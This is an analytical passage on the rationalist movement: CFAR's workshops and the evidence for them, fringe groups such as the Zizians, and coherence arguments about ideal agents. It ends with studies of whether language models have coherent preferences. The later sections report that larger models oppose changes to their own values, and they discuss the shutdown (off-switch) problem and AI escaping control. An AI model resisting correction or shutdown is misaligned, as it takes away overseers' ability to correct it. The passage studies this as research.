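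Salamon has since made the instructors part-time, partly to keep their income and sense of purpose from depending on CFAR. The instructors also try not to present themselves as authorities, and she wants guests to be able to influence the staff as much as the staff influence them. She has published CFAR's principles, plans to review them every three months, and will say publicly if she changes her mind. She also told potential donors that some former colleagues thought reopening was a bad idea.

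Salamon says the November 2025 workshop showed none of the old problems, as far as she could tell. One instructor reported liking the participants for the first time, instead of feeling at war with them. This is encouraging, but it was one workshop and the staff were judging their own work. Salamon was also raising money, which gave her a reason to emphasise how CFAR had changed. Her admissions about the past are more credible, because they could easily have put donors off. She rejects Duncan Sabien's more serious charge that staff neglected their duty of care to individual guests. She thinks the mistakes were in how CFAR affected people's thinking in groups.

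### Groups on the movement's edge

Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) says that the community has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Brennan is a rationalist and interviewed ten people connected with such groups, and others who knew the early community. Several interviewees were Brennan's friends or former partners, which made them unusually frank but also means that Brennan is not a detached observer.

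One of the groups was Leverage Research, which tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers drew diagrams of people's minds and practised "belief reporting", which meant firmly intending to tell the truth and then saying what one "really" believed. Someone who was briefly annoyed with their partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. The researchers also came to think that mental processes could pass between people through subtle facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Eventually some factions fought each other with occult rituals.

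Leverage's researchers lived together, and the organisation provided meals, transport and help in mental health crises. Many lost touch with people outside the organisation. The research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the groups that stayed fairly normal could not act as a check on the others.

The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, produced agreement more deliberately. When a follower objected to something he had done, the leader asked several others what they thought. If three said he was wrong and one said he was right, he sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector, who never found out about the other three.

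The most notorious group is the Zizians, loosely organized vegan anarchists whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, mentions a gun battle in Vermont that killed a border agent and a Zizian. A man allegedly murdered the main witness in a case against several members, although his only known contact with the group's leader was reading her blog. The man was under arrest when Brennan's essay appeared in August 2025, and no court had yet ruled on the allegation.

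Brennan thinks the Zizians acted on an obscure version of decision theory that told them always to escalate when threatened. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a different theory, in which the agent refuses to pay a blackmailer, which is not the same as attacking him. Still, the Zizians show how dangerous it can be to act on an abstract argument without asking whether the conclusion is monstrous. Brennan suggests that rationalists discuss "ethical injunctions", rules against doing certain things even when there seems to be a very good argument for doing them.

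Brennan asked people to describe an ordinary day in their group. Members of the worst groups described tense ten-hour conversations, such as one about whether eating the last chip showed a selfish attitude towards one's comrades. People in healthier groups had learned to drive, written stories or found programming jobs. One of them, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined a rationalist house called Benton House. He believed the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He is now a programmer who donates to charity.

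Blume's case suggests that vulnerability and a belief in enormous stakes do not have to end badly. It seems to matter more whether a group has a goal outside itself and can tell when it is failing. Even within Leverage, the team working on a cryptocurrency was healthier than the teams whose members spent their days analysing one another. Brennan thinks CFAR avoided the worst outcomes partly because it mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time.

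One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Checking this would require comparing the movement with, say, churches or start-ups of a similar size, which Brennan doesn't attempt. Leslie says that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians, and it would be unfair to judge thousands of people by a few violent ones.

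This defence is weaker for Leverage, because its researchers were following advice that the movement gives to everyone. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously and are willing to act unusually, and these habits do much more damage when the idea is wrong. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that some rationalists who distrust experts still want someone to follow. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said.

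### Self-criticism and agreement from outside

Much of the best evidence against the movement comes from people close to it. Salamon asked readers to tell her what CFAR was missing, and Brennan is a member. Han, a former enthusiast, says that rationalists "love self-criticism". So they can tolerate objections. But self-criticism does little to widen a community's reading or membership, because the critics have often read the same books and know the same people. Salamon's example also shows that the most important criticism may come years late.

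Supporters can also point out that the fear of AI didn't start on LessWrong. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more capable machines could cause a catastrophe in which they dominated people. In May 2023 hundreds of experts signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 AI professors, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern neural networks.

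Politicians took notice too. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes how the warning reached a speech to the European Parliament, and how Bengio came to chair a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. The review examines the unstated assumptions behind such warnings. Influence on governments shows that a belief has spread, but doesn't show that it is true.

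The scientists' agreement is better evidence, because most of them built their careers outside the movement and many had reasons to hope their work was safe. It counts against the claim that only members of a closed group could find the risk credible. But it does not support everything rationalists believe about AI. Someone can think extinction deserves serious attention without thinking that it is likely, that superintelligence will resemble an expected-utility maximiser, or that alignment research has almost no chance of succeeding in time.

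Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose a person is twice as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. If ten people judge it independently and all accept it, the odds that it is true increase by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one person judges it and the other nine trust that person, the odds only double. The 2023 signatories fall somewhere in between. Krueger, who proposed the statement, also writes on LessWrong, and some signatories had probably read the movement's arguments. But a person who reads an argument and checks it still provides much stronger evidence than one who defers to a friend.

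A more direct test would be to pay capable people with no ties to the movement to study AI risk for several months, with help from both believers and critics. If the case for AI risk is sound, it should persuade many of them without friendships or jobs in the movement to sway them. Predictions also help, if people make them before they know the outcome and record the failures.

Members can also check how they respond to evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will try to escape human control, and a 10% chance that the next system will misbehave in a certain test. If misbehaviour would raise their estimate to 50%, good behaviour has to lower it to about 17%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, must average 20%. The drop can be small, since a weak system might behave well only because it has no chance of succeeding. But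 if good behaviour would not reassure them at all, they cannot treat misbehaviour in the same test as evidence that they were right.

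## Does the training work?

CFAR has tried several times to measure what its workshops do for people. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) reports the largest attempt. Keys, a research associate at CFAR, surveyed 196 people about a week before a four-day workshop, and 135 of them answered again about a year later. Their average age was 27. The study had no control group of similar people who did not attend, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them away for a year.

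Keys gave each change as d, the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. If d is 0.45, the average participant after the workshop has a better score than about 67% of participants had before it. If d is 0.17, the figure is about 57%.

| Measure | Change (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
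| Finding emotions a help, not a hindrance | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of picking up useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | 0.17 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about one's own thinking and habits | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

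For the top row, participants rated how often they planned the tasks in a project, thought ahead about obstacles, looked up what others had done, and finished the project. They also reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. Of the 24 measures, 13 improved significantly. Chance alone would have produced about one such result, so something did change, at least in how people answered.

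Some gains had little to do with reasoning. Satisfaction with romantic life rose, mainly because 67% of participants now had a partner, up from 58%. Those with partners were about as satisfied as people with partners had been before.

The lack of change in income is weak evidence against the training. Falkovich expects people who train their thinking to get about 3% better each year. If the logarithm of income has a standard deviation of 0.8 in a group like this, which is plausible, a 3% raise is an effect of d = 0.04. The study's result of d = 0.05 is as consistent with Falkovich's claim as with no effect. The study would probably have detected a 25% raise, which is an effect of about d = 0.28.

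### Jack, Anne and George

Keys also tested participants' reasoning directly. Half of them answered each question before the workshop and the other half answered it afterwards, so that no one could remember it from an earlier test. Three of the tests covered calibration, anchoring (the pull of a number one has just seen) and framing (the effect of how a choice is worded). The participants as a whole showed no significant bias on any of these, so the tests could hardly show an improvement. Either the participants weren't very biased or there were too few participants to detect a bias.

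The fourth test was a puzzle by the psychologists Toplak and Stanovich. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

Most people choose "cannot be determined", because they don't know whether Anne is married. If she is, she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is "yes" in both cases, but people find it only if they work through each possibility.

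Before the workshop, 34% of participants answered this question correctly, and afterwards 43% did. With about 61 people in each half, a gap of nine points could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 26. Only 14% of the people in Toplak and Stanovich's study answered correctly, so CFAR's participants were already good at this before they arrived. In a 2012 survey, 46% of LessWrong users got it right, slightly more than the participants did after the workshop.

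The study found gains in how people felt and how they said they worked, but no clear gain in how well they reasoned. This is awkward for an organisation that teaches rationality, but it is only weak evidence that the workshops failed to improve reasoning, because the study tested reasoning with one puzzle, on about 120 people.

### Other explanations for the gains

Keys considered four ways in which the improvements could be misleading, and tried to check each of them.

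Participants may have given the answers they had learned to admire. CFAR teaches them to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful information. After four days of hearing this, someone might rate themselves higher on both without acting any differently. Keys accepts that these two results, which include the largest effects in the study, deserve less trust than the others. Keys also points out that people may have wanted to impress CFAR just as much before the workshop, but at that point nobody had taught them which answers would do so.

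A better check is to ask people who know the participants. CFAR was surveying two friends of each participant, before the workshop and about a year after it. Keys promised to publish the results, but they do not appear in CFAR's next major evaluation, its 2017 impact report.

The 61 people who never answered the second survey may have benefited less than those who did. If they did not change at all, every effect shrinks to 69%, so 0.45 becomes 0.31 and 0.17 becomes 0.12. Keys thought this assumption was too pessimistic, and had some evidence. The first tenth of people to reply had improved much more than everyone else, but among the rest, people who needed several reminders had improved nearly as much as those who needed none. CFAR also kept contacting people from the two latest workshops who hadn't replied until 42 of the 48 participants had answered, and their average improvement was the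 same as in the whole sample. These are good checks, so missing answers probably explain only a little of the effect.

Normal maturation seems too slow to explain the gains. According to other research, conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year among people in their twenties, compared with 0.24 in the study, and happiness doesn't rise at all. Because of CFAR's irregular schedule, the gap between the two surveys ranged from about six months to a year and a half. Keys used this variation to test whether participants had been improving steadily for other reasons. If so, those with longer gaps should have improved more, but they hadn't.

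This rules out steady growth but not a sudden change. Someone who has just decided to improve their life might sign up for a workshop, start exercising and look for a new job in the same month. They would be better off after six months, with no further improvement by fifteen months, whether or not the workshop helped.

The last problem is regression to the mean. If people tend to come when they feel unusually stuck, they will probably feel less stuck a year later whatever they do in between. Many guests had booked months ahead, so a bad patch had some time to pass before the first survey. Keys also asked five CFAR staff whether guests usually arrived at a low point or a high point, on a scale from −10 to 10. Their answers were +3, −4, +3, −2 and +2, which is mostly evidence that the staff didn't know.

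Only a randomised trial can deal with the last two problems properly. Azzam, Bates and Fairris (2022) studied a university "learning community" meant to stop first-year students from dropping out. They found no discernible effect when they assigned volunteers to it at random, but the effect looked large and statistically significant when they used methods without random assignment. CFAR's error need not be as large, because it compared people with their earlier selves rather than with people who stayed away, but it also studied people who had chosen to come.

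### The 2012 trial and the 2017 report

CFAR had already run one small randomised trial. In summer 2012 it admitted 15 applicants at random and used another 17 as controls. In December 2013 it reported that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen a year later, which it called "non-negligible evidence of absence". The admitted applicants did improve on a short measure of emotional stability (p = 0.002) and on self-efficacy, the belief that one can solve most problems with enough effort (p = 0.007).

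A trial this small has a good chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or larger, and almost no course could be expected to produce one that large. When such a trial does find a significant effect, its estimate is usually too high. In the 2015 study the same two traits improved again, by 0.13 for emotional stability and 0.16 for self-efficacy, which is a reason to believe the effects are real but small.

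CFAR's staff said they had asked a few people many questions to choose what to test later. They hoped to run a second trial if they could raise the money. They had also tried to measure the skill they cared about most by interviewing applicants on intellectual topics and scoring their reasoning, but the scores weren't reliable enough to use. A member of an early control group later complained that CFAR had never published the full results, and Keys agreed that this was a mistake. CFAR had withheld them because it thought the study was too small to be informative, but readers can't judge an organisation's successes fairly unless it publishes its dull results too.

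CFAR (2017) instead counted how many of its 894 alumni would now do more good because of CFAR. Staff read each person's survey answers and judged whether their current path was high-impact, whether it was much better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. They counted 159 people, or 18%. A person could qualify by giving $5,000 more to effective charities than they otherwise would have.

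CFAR also interviewed some of the alumni it thought were doing the most good, and asked what they would have done if they had never come across CFAR. The question is sensible because the answer that flatters the alumni is that they would have done well anyway. In an earlier case study, a doctoral student who couldn't bring herself to leave her university for MIRI talked it over with a CFAR instructor, used goal factoring to work out what she was afraid of losing, and found ways to keep it. The conversation plausibly helped her.

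But the count is weak evidence of whether people reason better. About half of the alumni didn't fill in the survey. The staff did the scoring themselves, using their own view of what does good. The 159 included 15 people who had worked with MIRI and 13 who had worked with CFAR or its summer camps. All 12 interviewees who worked directly on AI safety had known about the subject before they came. CFAR noted that its method would tend to miss people the organization had drawn away from something better. It also reported difficulty assessing whether its workshop for machine-learning researchers had achieved its main purpose of making them more careful thinkers.

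Readers asked why CFAR didn't repeat standard psychological tests after every workshop. Keys replied, in the discussion under *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, that CFAR still collected such measures but could not use them to improve its classes. The results took months to arrive, a single workshop had too few guests to separate a real change from noise, and knowing the group's average conscientiousness didn't help much in redesigning a class on trigger-action plans. This is a fair account of why the work is hard, but it also means that for years the instructors chose what to teach mainly by their own impressions, as Salamon has since acknowledged. When CFAR asked guests if they were glad they had come, they gave an average of 9.3 out of 10, but that rating doesn't measure whether they learned anything.

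### Why Scott Alexander expects little

Alexander had doubted the practical value of the training since 2009, before CFAR existed. He agreed that being sensible and scientifically literate helps enormously, but he doubted the value of "extreme rationality", the further techniques that people learn only from places like LessWrong. They had given him a lot of clarity, but he could think of almost no practical benefit. When another member asked readers to list how the techniques had changed their lives, only a handful replied. Alexander thought even those replies might be partly due to the placebo effect or to people's reluctance to admit they had wasted their time.

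He offered several explanations. Many people know what they should do and don't do it, so making better decisions doesn't help them. In business and daily life, most people already think well enough, just as a pool player can pot a ball without knowing any calculus. And success depends on so many other things, from height to social skills, that the effect of one more skill is hard to notice. He suggested that readers count their decisions for a week and note how often a special technique changed one. He tried it for a few days and found that he almost never used the techniques, and didn't reliably act on the results when he did.

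In his reply to Falkovich ten years later, he added an argument from economics. People have wanted money, friends and love for thousands of years, so if a few bloggers could work out a technique for getting more of them just by thinking, somebody else would probably have found it already. He compared such a technique to a $100 bill left lying on the ground for 4,000 years. He expects rationality to be most useful for strange questions that human brains did not evolve to handle and that few people have had a reason to study. He noted that doctors get the mammogram puzzle wrong but usually cope with real patients.

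Alexander also thought that examining one's mental blocks at a workshop looked a lot like therapy. In his reading of the research, most kinds of therapy help about equally, and their particular techniques add little to the effect of a sympathetic listener and some hope. As for basketball, he pointed out that players get better by playing. Likewise, a salesman who wants to practise should sell things, and a rationality class takes time away from that.

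Falkovich answered that the market for good advice works badly. Hardly anyone makes money by helping people find happy relationships, and a dating app loses a customer whenever it succeeds. He had clever friends who picked shares by intuition without checking their results, or stayed for years in jobs they hated because they had no method for deciding to leave. He also thought the world was changing too quickly for traditional wisdom to keep up.

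Someone else in the discussion gave a stronger reply, using the example of trigger-action plans. These are very simple and work well in experiments, yet no earlier culture seems to have made much use of them, and psychologists described them clearly only in the 1990s. If people could overlook them for 4,000 years, they may have overlooked other things. Alexander said the example confused him and that his opponent might be right about it. One counterexample is enough to show that the economic argument can't settle the matter without experiments, though it doesn't show that there are many more.

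The two men also disagreed about Bitcoin. A LessWrong post discussed it in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. In a later survey of Alexander's readers, 15% of those who had come from LessWrong said they had made over $1,000 from cryptocurrency, and 3% said over $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C because most members had ignored an easy chance to make a fortune. In *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?*, Falkovich gave it an A. He argued that most of the 1,289 respondents from LessWrong had joined too late or had no money to spare, and he estimated that at most 1% of Americans had made that much.

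Neither grade is good evidence of whether the training works. LessWrong readers are disproportionately young programmers, and young programmers bought Bitcoin early whether or not they read about biases. A fair comparison would be with readers of another technology forum. Both men also picked the example after they knew how it turned out, and nobody counted the members who lost money on equally strange ideas.

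Alexander had made a similar point about Falkovich himself, who said that his finances, friendships, love life and mental health had all improved a great deal since he found LessWrong. Alexander thought an intelligent and motivated person would have done equally well with some other philosophy of self-improvement. Falkovich agreed that selection was a problem, and when he reviewed his essay a year later he concluded that the training works mostly for people who seek it out. He also said he had not meant to defend the CFAR techniques that were "basically therapy packaged for skeptical nerds".

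By the end, their views had moved closer together. Alexander said the community had definitely improved his life by giving him better friends and exposing him to good ideas, but he doubted that the techniques were responsible. Keys says that CFAR's surveys can't separate the effects of the techniques from those of the community, because they measure everything that followed from going to a workshop, including the friends people made there.

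### Training tested by outsiders

Psychologists outside the movement have run better experiments on narrower skills. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) compared computer games that let people practise avoiding certain biases and gave them feedback with training videos about the same biases. Its two experiments covered six biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks). The games reduced bias by at least 31% straight away and by at least 23% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 18% at both times.

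The effects of one short session lasted for months, which contradicts Kahneman's most pessimistic remarks. But people who do well on a kind of question they have practised may only have learned to recognise a test. It is harder to transfer the skill to a new setting where nothing reminds them to use it.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether training against confirmation bias carries over to a decision outside the training. The study trained 290 graduate students and had them solve a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without telling them that the two were connected. Some students were scheduled to do the case before the training and others after it. Those who had already been trained were less likely to choose the worse option, which appealed to people who looked only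 for evidence in its favour. CFAR would need this kind of result to show that its training works. However, the study measured only a single decision in a classroom, and the timetable did not assign students quite at random.

The best evidence about forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran with colleagues. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events around the world, in a tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored. Some first took less than an hour of training on probability and common biases. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that the training improved Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, by 6% to 11% in each of four years. Someone who would have scored 0.200 without it could expect between 0.178 and 0.188.

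The gain was small, but the training took an hour, and the forecasts were about real events whose outcomes nobody knew. The result supports the movement's claim that people can learn to hold more accurate beliefs. It doesn't show that people who get better at forecasting foreign elections also choose better careers. CFAR admired the project and said in 2013 that it hoped to use it to get ratings of its own.

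So there is reasonable evidence for the parts of the training that resemble these experiments, including scored forecasting, practice with feedback on particular biases, and trigger-action plans. There is much less evidence that four days of training in many techniques makes someone generally more rational.

### A trial that would settle more

To find out, someone would have to assign applicants to workshops at random, and in much larger numbers than in 2012. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

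2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

| True effect (d) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 78 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 |
| 0.04 | 9,800 |

An effect of 0.2 is a sensible target because it is close to what Keys found for happiness and life satisfaction. The last row corresponds roughly to Falkovich's 3% raise after one year. Detecting that would require sending 9,800 people on a retreat, which is unlikely to happen, so his claim about income will probably remain untested in that form.

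If people's scores before the workshop correlate at 0.7 with their scores afterwards, researchers can use the earlier scores to remove about half of the noise, which cuts the number of people needed in each group from 392 to 200. But people at the same retreat influence one another, so 25 of them give less information than 25 strangers. Even a slight resemblance within each retreat (an intraclass correlation of 0.02) would raise the number to about 296. If 31% then failed to answer the final survey, as in 2015, the researchers would need to start with about 430 people in each group.

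The second group should go on an equally long and pleasant retreat with similar people and enthusiastic teachers, but with different content, such as public speaking or ordinary career advice. Alexander mainly suspects that friendship, attention and a break from routine cause any improvement, and a comparison with people who stayed at home couldn't test that. Everyone would know which retreat they had attended, so it wouldn't be a true placebo, but both groups would have some reason to think they had improved.

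At CFAR's old fee of $3,900, 860 places would cost about $3.4 million, slightly less than Open Philanthropy gave CFAR in total. Recruiting participants might be harder than raising the money. With 25 people at each, the trial would need about 17 workshops and as many comparison retreats. CFAR could have filled the workshops in two or three years at its pre-2020 pace, but it now runs far fewer of them.

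The researchers should not work for CFAR, and they should publish their plan before they start. The plan should name one main outcome, because anyone who measures 24 things can expect about one to improve by luck. The best choice is probably the accuracy of participants' forecasts over the following year. Half of the questions could be about the news and half about the participants' own lives, such as whether they will finish a project by June or still be in the same job at Christmas. Planning and self-deception matter most in the personal questions. Accuracy could be measured with a Brier score, which is hard to improve by giving the answers CFAR would like.

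Other outcomes would test the rest of what CFAR hopes for:

- Before the draw, each person writes down three goals for the year. Judges who don't know which retreat the person attended later decide how far they got.
- Some months afterwards, everyone makes a decision that contains a hidden trap, as Sellier and colleagues' students did, in a task that seems to have nothing to do with the retreat.
- Two friends of each person answer the same questions about them before and after.
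- The researchers ask about income, hours worked and life satisfaction, so that they can compare the results with the 2015 study.
- They also record mental-health crises, which CFAR itself warns about, because an average can improve while a few people are badly hurt.

Alexander and Falkovich could make the trial more useful by saying beforehand what result would change their minds. If the workshop group forecast better and made more progress on their goals than the comparison group, Alexander's explanation in terms of friendship and attention would be harder to defend. If both groups improved equally, CFAR could still claim that its retreats help people, but not that its techniques are the reason.

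Single techniques are much cheaper to test, because people can learn them online. For example, researchers could recruit 800 people who are about to start a project. Half would spend twenty minutes using Murphyjitsu, imagining that the project has already failed and asking why. The other half would spend twenty minutes listing what might go wrong. A few months later, the researchers would count how many in each group had finished on time.

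## Do capable minds come to resemble the ideal agent?

Even if workshops make people only slightly better at reasoning, minds might become more like the ideal agent as they become more capable. The prediction that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility depends on this, because it assumes that capable systems stop wasting resources. Critics doubt that an agent has to maximise expected utility to avoid waste. They also doubt that anyone could predict much about an agent from knowing that it maximises expected utility. Since 2025, researchers have tested how coherent AI models are.

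### The egg and the album

In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, Yudkowsky claims that every kind of incoherence corresponds to some dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves this about preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losing money, and Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs rather than preferences. Showing that a capable agent will satisfy the theorem's four axioms requires money-pump arguments, which Thornley thinks fail for the first axiom, completeness.

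Completeness means that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone can have a Fabergé egg or get back a lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, as they would be between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one option would make them prefer it. But if the egg came with an extra dollar, they might still prefer neither. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom forbids it.

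Gaps seem to allow a money pump. Someone who owns the egg and a dollar could swap both for the album, since they don't prefer what they are giving up. They could then swap the album for the egg alone, for the same reason. They would end up a dollar worse off than when they started.

They can avoid this by never taking anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Once they have given up the egg and the dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. The rule hasn't completed their preferences, since they still have no preference between the egg and the album, and it hasn't made them act against any preference.

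Thornley shows that this holds generally for agents that know which offers are coming and whose strict preferences are transitive. Such an agent gives up an option only if something no worse will be available later. Everything the rule forbids is worse than what the agent gave up, so that later option can't be worse than anything forbidden. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they don't establish those axioms either. Cubitt and Sugden had already shown in *On money pumps* (2001) that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

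One defender of the coherence arguments replied that if people have no preference between two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction makes him money, and they won't object. This would work on someone who considers each trade separately, but not on someone who follows the rule. Another defender reasonably asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful AI that has such gaps in its preferences but doesn't behave stupidly.

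A better reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose out when it can't foresee its offers. Suppose an agent wants to save both lives and forests but has no exchange rate between them. It declines an offer to save two lives by sacrificing one forest, and later declines an offer to save two forests by sacrificing one life. Accepting both would have saved one life and one forest. If the agent had known about both offers in advance, Thornley's rule would have stopped it from declining twice. Without that knowledge, it could still have avoided the loss by valuing a life and a forest equally, because it would then have accepted each offer. So an agent that makes thousands of decisions in an unpredictable world has a reason to complete its preferences, though this doesn't prove that it will.

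Developers might want to preserve some gaps in an agent's preferences. Thornley, who posts on LessWrong as EJT, points out that a useful agent must prefer some better plan to a worse one. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't be indifferent between shutdown and each plan. If it is indifferent between shutdown and the worse plan, for example, it must prefer the better plan to shutdown, which gives it a reason to keep running. An agent with a gap between shutdown and each plan has no such reason. Gaps may therefore offer a way around the off-switch problem, which the designs in *Corrigibility* failed to solve, but only if they persist as the agent becomes more capable.

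### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in 2018. Even a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the exact series of twitches it makes and 0 to every other history of the world. A function like this exists for any behaviour, so saying that a machine maximises expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour, and doesn't imply that the machine will seek resources or resist shutdown.

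The theorem is even less informative in a world without chance. If an agent always knew what would happen, it would not need the axioms about lotteries, and coherence would mean only that it could rank the outcomes. It would be odd if that ability alone made a machine dangerous.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. One connection is that some utility functions are much simpler than the behaviour they explain. For example, a set of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs. If one list of 500 numbers predicts what an agent chooses from nearly all of those pairs, we have learned something about the agent that we wouldn't learn from a function that merely records everything it does.

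To predict dangerous behaviour, one also has to assume that the agent cares about outcomes in the world and that more resources would help it bring them about. A chess program is far better than any human at reaching checkmate, but it doesn't take over other computers to win more games, because it can only choose moves on a board.

Defenders, including Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that training supplies the missing assumption. This is a good argument, but it depends mostly on how companies train AI and little on the coherence theorems. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) takes a middle position, that coherence can push an agent toward pursuing goals even if it doesn't guarantee that the agent will. If so, we need to measure how strong that pressure is.

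### Consistency and wealth in people

If incoherence is harmful, consistent people should do better than inconsistent ones. The economists Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman tested this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). They asked 1,182 Dutch adults to make 25 decisions each. Every decision involved dividing a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one, chosen at random with equal odds, would pay out. The price of putting money into each account changed between decisions.

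Suppose a unit costs 1 in the first account and 2 in the second. Someone with a budget of 100 chooses 20 units in the first and 40 in the second, although 40 in the first and 20 in the second would have cost only 80. When the prices are reversed, they choose 40 and 20, although 20 and 40 would have cost only 80. No stable preference explains both choices if the person wants more money rather than less. The researchers scored each person by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove such contradictions. This person would score 0.8, and a perfectly consistent one would score 1.

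The average score was about 0.88. People whose score was one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after the economists allowed for income, education and other differences.

This correlation is some evidence that consistency helps people save, but careful people might both answer consistently and save more, without the consistency causing the saving. A high score also doesn't show that someone chooses well. A person who always put everything in the first account would score 1, even though the other account was just as likely to pay and was sometimes much cheaper. And the score measures whether someone maximises some utility function, which is a weaker requirement than maximising expected utility.

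### The evidence that AI models have coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the strongest case that AI models become more coherent as they become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers pooled the answers from both orderings of the options. "Preference" here just means what a model tends to choose.

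They then gave each outcome a utility with some random variation, described by a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the pizza eater's, compared with about 25% if preferences were random. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

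GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values, as the argument about shared subgoals predicts. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

One of their results is evidence against capable models coming to resemble the ideal agent, although they don't present it that way. GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, as people often do, and a hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.5t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $100 now to $120 next month, because 120 / 1.5 is only 80. But it prefers $120 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve, because 120 / 7.5 is 16 and 100 / 7 is about 14. If it uses the same curve a year later, it will reverse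 that second choice. Someone could therefore charge it a small fee now to switch to the later payment, and another in a year to switch back.

### Harder tests of the same claim

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices doesn't show whether a model has values that extend to new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) by making outcomes from the earlier study better or worse in small steps. For instance, a statement about religious freedom might range from weak to strong protection of worship. They built 100 "ladders" of seven steps and compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one.

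On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves passed. Pass rates ranged from 10% for a base model, without the later stages of training, to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. Models nearly always recognised the better of two steps from the same ladder, so they had understood the statements.

Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the largest model was not the most coherent:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
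|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

This is good evidence that coherence doesn't simply rise with size. But the test is strict, because a single small dip makes a whole curve fail, and most curves came very close to moving steadily in one direction. The test can also be too easy, because a model that always chose the ladder statement, however good or bad, would pass every time. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose average curves were nearly flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of its comparisons showed a reliable trend across the steps.

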